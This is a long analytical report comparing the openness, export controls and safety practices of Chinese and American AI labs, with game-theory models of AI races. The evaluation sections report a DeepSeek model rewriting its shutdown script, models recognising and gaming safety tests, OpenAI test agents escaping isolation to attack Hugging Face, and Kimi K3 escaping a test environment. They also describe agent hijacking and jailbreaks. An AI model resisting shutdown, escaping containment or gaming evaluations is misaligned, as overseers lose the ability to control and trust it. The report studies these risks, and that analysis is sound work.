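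2. They compared the change in forks associated with China with the change in forks associated with the United States.
3. They repeated the comparison for projects that had nothing to do with language models and subtracted the result, which removes trends that affect all software.

The difference between the two countries was greatest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues had no direct record of where the developers lived, so they used the time of day, assigning forks made from hour 0 through hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. That gives China 18 of the 24 hours.

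If the times were recorded in universal time, as they are in GitHub's public records, the hours counted as Chinese include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. If forks were spread evenly over the day, three quarters would be attributed to China, and a worldwide rise would look three times as large there as in the United States. The measured rise for China was about 12 times the American one, so the unequal split of hours probably does not explain all of the difference. But nobody can tell from these data how much of the increase came from China and how much from Europe or India.

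Other events could have affected the counts. DeepSeek released V3 just over three weeks after the last set of controls, and a popular Chinese model would have led to more forks even without the controls. ChatGPT is less of a problem for this part of the study, since OpenAI released it after the five weeks following the October 2022 controls had ended.

ChatGPT could also have influenced the study's finding that China moved towards research on saving compute. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers up to the end of 2025 for six topics, including compression and running models on small devices. Their formula compares the number of papers in each country, but a shift in emphasis would appear in each topic's share of a country's research. China's AI research was growing quickly overall, so the country could have produced more papers on compression without giving the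 subject more emphasis.

The study also found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open models in papers at similar rates, as did researchers at American companies. American patents, however, often named Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to mention Chinese technology, in which case much of its commercial use would not appear in patents. Another possibility is that American companies experiment with Chinese models but seldom build products on them. Timing may be a third reason, because the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

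The controls also applied to every lab in China at once, so Jin and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare them with. A better test of whether the controls caused labs to publish their weights would track individual labs and check whether those with the fewest chips published the most.

### China's proposed export controls

Beijing became more protective of Chinese AI in 2026. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Around June the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups.

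Xi called for openness and sharing in his speech on 17 July, but Webster thinks many observers read too much into that line. Xi's next point was about security and control, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. A 2017 government plan also used the phrase about openness, before anyone in China had a large language model to release. Webster concluded in August that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

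A more specific answer came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's export catalogue. The existing catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of restricted ones, as MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) sets out. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft item by item, explains that it would restrict a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

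- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first condition would apply to few, if any, current Chinese models. A model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. The second condition matters more. It covers Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), but not LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

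The third condition could apply to a model of any size and is the hardest to predict. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft does not specify which rankings count. A lab might not know whether its model is restricted until the scores come out.

The draft would ban outright the export of large models trained on what the government classes as core national data, and of AI agents built for defence and other highly sensitive work.

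The proposed controls favour open releases but do not fully exempt them. The open-source exemption that Stan (2026) reported in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* covers only technology that is already public. A lab would need a licence to publish the weights of a new model that meets one of the conditions, but it would receive the licence automatically. In the Commerce Ministry's question-and-answer statement, a spokesperson said companies could in most such cases export as soon as they had reported. The controls no longer apply once the weights are public, so officials would have to stop a dangerous release before it happened.

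Selling access would be simpler still, because a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface without an export licence. It would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, but could get one automatically if it used its own overseas cloud. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing would rather keep intellectual property and research at home and sell access abroad. The rules would therefore give labs a small reason to prefer closed services, even though the ministry says it wants to encourage open source.

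That preference conflicts with the shortage of chips, because Chinese labs need computing power abroad to serve many foreign customers. EconoTimes reported that researchers at several of these labs have asked whether the rules cover models they train or run on foreign companies' servers. If they do, a lab like Moonshot would face a Chinese limit on overseas computing as well as the American one.

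The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. By 28 October the ministries had published neither an amended version nor a final catalogue, according to Token Runner. One requirement took effect at once, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list. Registration gives officials information but not the formal veto that a licensing requirement would.

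It has not stopped open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by the same day. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, well above the 2-trillion limit. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open models without doing so.

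At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a stricter system, with three levels of control for open-source AI. Developers would only have to file basic tools with the government, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or within China. The October draft has no such domestic limits, but officials could get a similar result abroad by attaching conditions to the automatic licences.

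Officials would be most likely to restrict open releases if open models became a danger to China itself. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents using AI, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so its release did little to test the government's tolerance.

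### If the labs closed

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights but all stayed in business, that would show that having many labs does not by itself make an industry open. How they stopped would also help explain why they had been open before. If they stopped one at a time as their sales grew, the commercial explanation would look stronger. If they all stopped after an order from Beijing, that would show the government's priorities but very little about what the labs wanted.

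If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, it would also be easier to tell whether the Chinese industry has benefited more from having many labs or from the sharing between them. If Chinese models still kept pace with American ones, competition among many labs would probably have mattered more than shared weights. If they fell behind, sharing would be the more likely source of their earlier progress, provided that chip supplies and access to American models had not changed at the same time.

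Labs could also keep their weights private and go on publishing technical reports. Z.ai and Meituan learned how DeepSeek's sparse attention worked from its published description, so ideas like that could still spread. Companies that run Chinese models on their own servers would lose more. They could keep the versions they had downloaded, but for a newer model they would have to send their data to a Chinese service or look for another supplier.

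## What the labs do about safety

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much more about safety than the leading Chinese labs. Each has a safety framework, which is a published account of the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had none as of June 2026. The gap is narrower in grades based on testing the models than in grades based on documents, and American companies differ from one another more than the average American company differs from the average Chinese one. Size and money explain little of these differences in either country.

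### Safety frameworks

A framework commits a lab to a procedure for each new model:

1. The lab identifies ways its models could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the danger would become serious, and tests each model against them.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the lab adds safeguards, such as filters on requests or better protection of the weights, or holds the model back.
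4. It says who makes these decisions and who checks them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines frameworks like these. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Five of the nine companies in its July edition had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), Meta and xAI. The three Chinese companies and France's Mistral had none.

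The index's reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed. It defines its thresholds, gives one officer responsibility for the policy and provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Few of the frameworks state thresholds as numbers, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed one.

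The American labs have also retreated from some of their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if a model came close to certain limits, and all four have since weakened or dropped the pledge. Some now exempt themselves if a competitor is less careful, which leaves little of the original promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

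At least 12 companies had a safety framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 index covers 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They judged each company against a fixed standard, not against the other companies, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

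| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
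| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's overall grade was C+ and Google DeepMind's was C. OpenAI's was C in the index's table but C+ in its text. The C is consistent with how the index converted the other scores.

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. Anthropic and xAI are two grades apart. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The index does not include Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance, because companies were chosen mainly by their position on a public leaderboard in April.

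"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The three leading labs test versions of their models with refusals removed, because refusals may hide what a model can do. They also use outside testers and pay people who find flaws. OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, and one reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research or scheme against its developers.

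No company had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, to measure how much the model helps. Almost none had a fully independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing before public release can therefore come too late to catch problems inside the company.

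### What grades based on documents miss

Z.ai and Alibaba received an F for risk assessment, where a company has to publish its tests to score well. For current harms they received a C-, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. The gap with the American companies is narrower there partly because that domain relies heavily on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves, and partly because it counts lawsuits, military work and other matters that lowered the American companies' scores. DeepSeek also did poorly on the benchmarks, so its low score is not due only to how little it publishes.

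The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A lab that tests thoroughly in private and one that does not test at all can both get an F. The institute also has to take companies' statements at face value, which may raise the grade of a lab that writes well about its own work.

The largest count of Chinese safety disclosures has the same problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the companies published safety results specific to the model for 31 of these releases, and for only nine by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, although the companies may have tested them privately.

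These numbers are low enough to show that publishing safety results is rare in China. They are less useful for comparing countries, because the article gives no American figure. Counting releases also gives every model equal weight, so a developer that tests its flagship carefully but releases ten small models without results would score 1 out of 11.

CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated research institute, invited developers to register for a round of safety tests in June and July 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT planned to publicise the results and issue certificates, but it has mostly kept models anonymous in its results. Customers can learn from anonymous results how Chinese models perform in general, but not which ones performed poorly.

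Law also affects what companies publish. Several American states require, or will soon require, large developers to publish a safety framework. Filings with China's model registry may give officials safety evidence that nobody else sees. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that China's rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators than Western companies had.

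Other indicators favour companies with business in the West. The index gives credit for reporting to the G7, to which China does not belong, for signing the European Union's code of practice, and for answering the institute's own survey. To make the grading fairer, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain. Language may still matter, since most reviewers work in North America or Britain and can more easily miss a document in Chinese.

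A small company may also lack the staff to write long safety reports, though Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba and xAI, which have far more money, did not.

### Commitments and guidance in China

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments from an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these closely mirror the promises developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that year. The Seoul signatories agreed to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. Eighteen months after signing the Chinese version, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published such a framework. Chinese companies renewed the commitments in Shanghai in 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them.

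The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a safety framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese group that researches AI safety and advises companies. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend its release, its development or both.

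The laboratory used the framework to test leading models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. All the models were in the green or yellow zones. That finding is now out of date, because in August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Concordia's own risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

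Many of the methods came from abroad. The laboratory's researchers ran tests with Inspect, software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark remarked that both the risks they studied and their methods had moved closer to British and American practice. A 2025 CAICT safety report also drew on foreign research and standards (Ding, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, now chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting he called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

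Chinese institutions have not always shared foreign researchers' priorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks.

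Chinese companies seem to mainly follow the government's lead on safety. The index's reviewers criticised all three Chinese companies for deferring to regulators and called this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity". Following the rules still has some value. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, for example, official guidelines from September 2025 set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, though they do not explicitly address frontier risks. But a company that waits for instructions will act late whenever its models develop faster than the rules.

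In its latest survey, *State of AI Safety in China* (July 2026), Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that the research groups are concentrated at universities. The increase is therefore better evidence of academic interest than of what companies do with their own models, even though many of the labs' researchers are students.

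Several labs changed their practices after the index's June deadline. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Concordia AI also described how DeepSeek was trying to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

The table compares practice at nine labs. For companies in the index, most entries come from the July edition.

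| Lab | Own safety framework | Tests and outside evaluation | Safety staff and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Strong tests for scheming and AI research; no independent audit of its tests | Officer in charge of the framework; published whistleblower policy |
| OpenAI | Yes | Broadest range of tests; paid outside testers | Safety Advisory Group; published whistleblower policy; regular reports on misuse |
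| Google DeepMind | Yes | Less detailed test reports; paid outside testers | No clear authority to halt a release; some information on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba | No | Publishes some results on misaligned behaviour | Safety work by both the Qwen team and a company security team |
| Z.ai | No | No published safeguard results for GLM-5.2; American government tests of the same model | Dedicated safety team; some arrangements for incidents |
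| DeepSeek | No | Commissioned an outside test of V4 Pro | No published whistleblower policy |
| Moonshot | Not in the index | British and American government tests of Kimi K3 | New limits on cyberattacks in October 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not in the index | Outside groups tested earlier models | Not in the index |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, with Concordia AI | Tests leading models for seven kinds of danger | Director chairs a national standards group |

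### Tests by the American government

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It is not a neutral party, as it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It also scores models on how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which has little to do with the dangers that safety frameworks cover. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

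That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One of its main safety findings was that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than the leading American ones. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

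A year later, Z.ai did much better on the same kind of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks on the model succeeded. CAISI then searched automatically for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But when they asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating a harmful purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyberattack ability, misuse safeguards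 or hijacking.

The comparison depends on which safeguards are in place. A developer can train a model to refuse requests and can also add filters that check requests and answers. In the misuse tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and did not test Z.ai's online service. The results fairly show what someone who downloads the model can do with it, but they may understate how well Z.ai protects its own service. Someone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals, which CAISI did not attempt.

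CAISI turned off the American models' filters to measure their hacking ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came next, scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though it usually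 stopped about halfway.

CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The American models also attempted them, but only because the testers had disabled their filters. So although Kimi K3 was worse at hacking, someone without special access might have got more help from it than from an American model with its filters on.

### Tests by companies and independent groups

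DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, an outside consultancy, to evaluate V4 Pro 0813, an updated version of V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. A consultancy that hopes for more work still has some reason to go easy on a client, but the report includes several results that DeepSeek probably did not welcome.

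Concordia AI compared V4 Pro 0813 with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

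Its safeguards were easier to defeat. When the testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails around the model improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails out. Concordia AI concluded that releasing a less capable model is not necessarily less risky.

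In tests of whether it would accept being shut down, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested and might behave differently in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them almost as often as American models.

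The timing limits how much the evaluation could have influenced the release. If "0813" stands for 13 August, Concordia AI published its findings more than three months after the model came out. It may have given DeepSeek earlier results in private, but outside users had to decide without them whether to trust the model.

Concordia AI also tracks many models over time. In an earlier round, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low risk scores, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved in some areas, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry but safety against loss of control was not.

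Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, tested DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2. One of the four matched or beat Claude and GPT, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. Chinese models evidently vary a good deal, so DeepSeek's results are a poor guide to MiniMax's.

Anthropic has tested Chinese models too. Its security researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), report that on 100 tasks from an internal hacking benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. If they tried each task once, that is four successes against six, too few to say which model is better. More importantly, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Within about half a year of Mythos's restricted release, anyone could download a Chinese model with some of the same ability.

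Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese labs, so it has a reason to emphasise such findings. CAISI's mission gives it a similar reason, while Concordia AI was working for a Chinese client. It is therefore significant that CAISI and Concordia AI agree that the Chinese models they tested were less dangerous than the best American ones in 2026, and that the Chinese models' built-in safeguards were not enough to prevent misuse.

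### Small and large labs

If large companies were safer because they could afford more safety work, the larger companies within each country should score higher on safety. In the United States, they don't consistently do so. Anthropic came first in the safety index despite having much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. xAI, one of the five best-equipped labs in the world, scored only 0.65, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Meta, which makes enormous profits from advertising, scored half as much as Anthropic.

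In China, Z.ai and Alibaba scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.87, although Alibaba is a far larger company. Z.ai was more open than its Chinese competitors about its safety work, and Alibaba did better on governance. DeepSeek, another small company, scored about half as much.

This comparison covers only eight companies, so it cannot rule out a modest effect of size. All five American companies are also rich by Chinese standards, so their scores do not show what a lab with little money would do. Safety tests need chips and skilled staff, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how China's AI industry has to work around its shortage of computing power in safety as well as elsewhere. A small lab might skip tests it cannot afford. But a framework or a whistleblower policy costs very little to write, so lack of money does not explain why Alibaba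 and DeepSeek have neither.

Wealth did not prevent the most serious known accident either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many Chinese labs publish their models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be looking more for information about how the test was scored than for the answers.

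OpenAI had just received the index's best marks for risk assessment, based on evidence collected before the break-in. A large test programme can find dangers that a small lab would miss, but it also involves running powerful agents on dangerous tasks, and OpenAI failed to contain its agents. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, also broke out of a British government test environment, according to an American security firm cited in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The article also mentions similar breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

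## Whether more developers make safety harder to secure

Having more developers makes safety harder to secure if several of them are close to the frontier and nobody can hold them all to the same rules. A regulator with that power would offset much of the added difficulty, but neither country has one for the most severe risks. American labs have made voluntary promises and face state laws on disclosure and audits, none of which limits how fast they develop AI. China requires companies to file public AI services with regulators before launch, but its tests mostly check for unlawful content.

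### The race to the precipice

The standard model of the problem comes from a short Oxford report. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team trades safety for speed:

- c is the team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
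- c − s is the team's score. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome.

The value of µ determines how much recklessness helps a team compete. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which equals the whole difference between the best and worst possible teams if µ is 1, and a tenth of that difference if µ is 10.

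Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

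With three teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.67, so the chance of disaster is 33%. If one team cut its safety level by 0.03, it would gain 0.01 from winning more often and lose 0.01 from the extra risk, so it has no reason to do so. With ten teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win more dangerous.

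Halving e has the same effect in this formula as halving the number of teams. An agreement that made losing less painful could therefore offset the effect of having many teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to examine one such idea, a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level the second team gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

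| What each team knows | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 1, ten teams | µ = 10, three teams | µ = 10, ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 83% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 82% | 7% | 22% |

Ten teams are safer than three in only one of these cases, when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of ten teams is rarely weak. Ten teams become safer than three when µ reaches about 7.3. When everyone's capability is known, adding teams always raises the risk, because the leader's average lead shrinks from a quarter of µ with three teams to an eleventh of µ with ten.

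Real labs are closest to the bottom row. They publish benchmark scores and can test each other's products, although they may keep their newest models secret.

### Later models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, had labs choose their speed instead of their level of safety. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard over the period by at least

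N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The parameter κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it creates, and the second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. For three labs the total is 8.3%, while a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would accept a month's delay for a reduction in danger of only 0.25%.

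| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. When Gan started from 25% instead, the difference between racing and a common rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

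Most of the increase in risk comes with the third and fourth labs. By then each lab uses all the compute it can for research, so a fifth lab changes nothing unless it adds a danger of its own. Gan found that when each new lab does add its own danger, total risk keeps rising at least up to five labs, the most tested.

In this model, every new lab also starts with as much compute as the others, whereas Chinese labs have to divide a limited supply of chips. But a limited supply may not prevent a race. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that when a fixed pool of resources was split among more labs, a larger share of it went towards speed.

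Labs may also slow down without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies. In one pattern, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. But both companies may also keep racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

In that pattern, the company that is behind always races, and people seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and their fear of falling behind, as well as their willingness to take risks. If labs behave this way, having more of them is more dangerous because more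 are behind at any time.

Experiments like this leave out much of what makes AI races dangerous. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game to more than two companies. In that game, an unsafe step moves a company forward 1.5 spaces instead of 1 but raises only that company's own risk of a setback. A real catastrophe would also hurt its rivals and everyone else.

### The case for many developers

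Extra developers protect against only some of the errors a single lab might make. If one lab's model is unreliable, customers can switch to another lab's. But if any single lab could cause a catastrophe, each extra lab adds another way for it to happen. Suppose each lab independently had a 2% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 6% with three labs and 18% with ten.

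A stronger argument for having many developers is that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, but their model treats mergers only as a gain in safety and has no variable for the harm a safe but unaccountable monopoly could do. However, having many companies does little to limit the power of a government that can give orders to all of them.

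Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people choose Anthropic over other offers because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This works only if several employers compete for the same people.

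Labs have copied each other, first in adopting safety frameworks and later in weakening their promises to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are, in his view, far too low.

### How well the models fit the two industries

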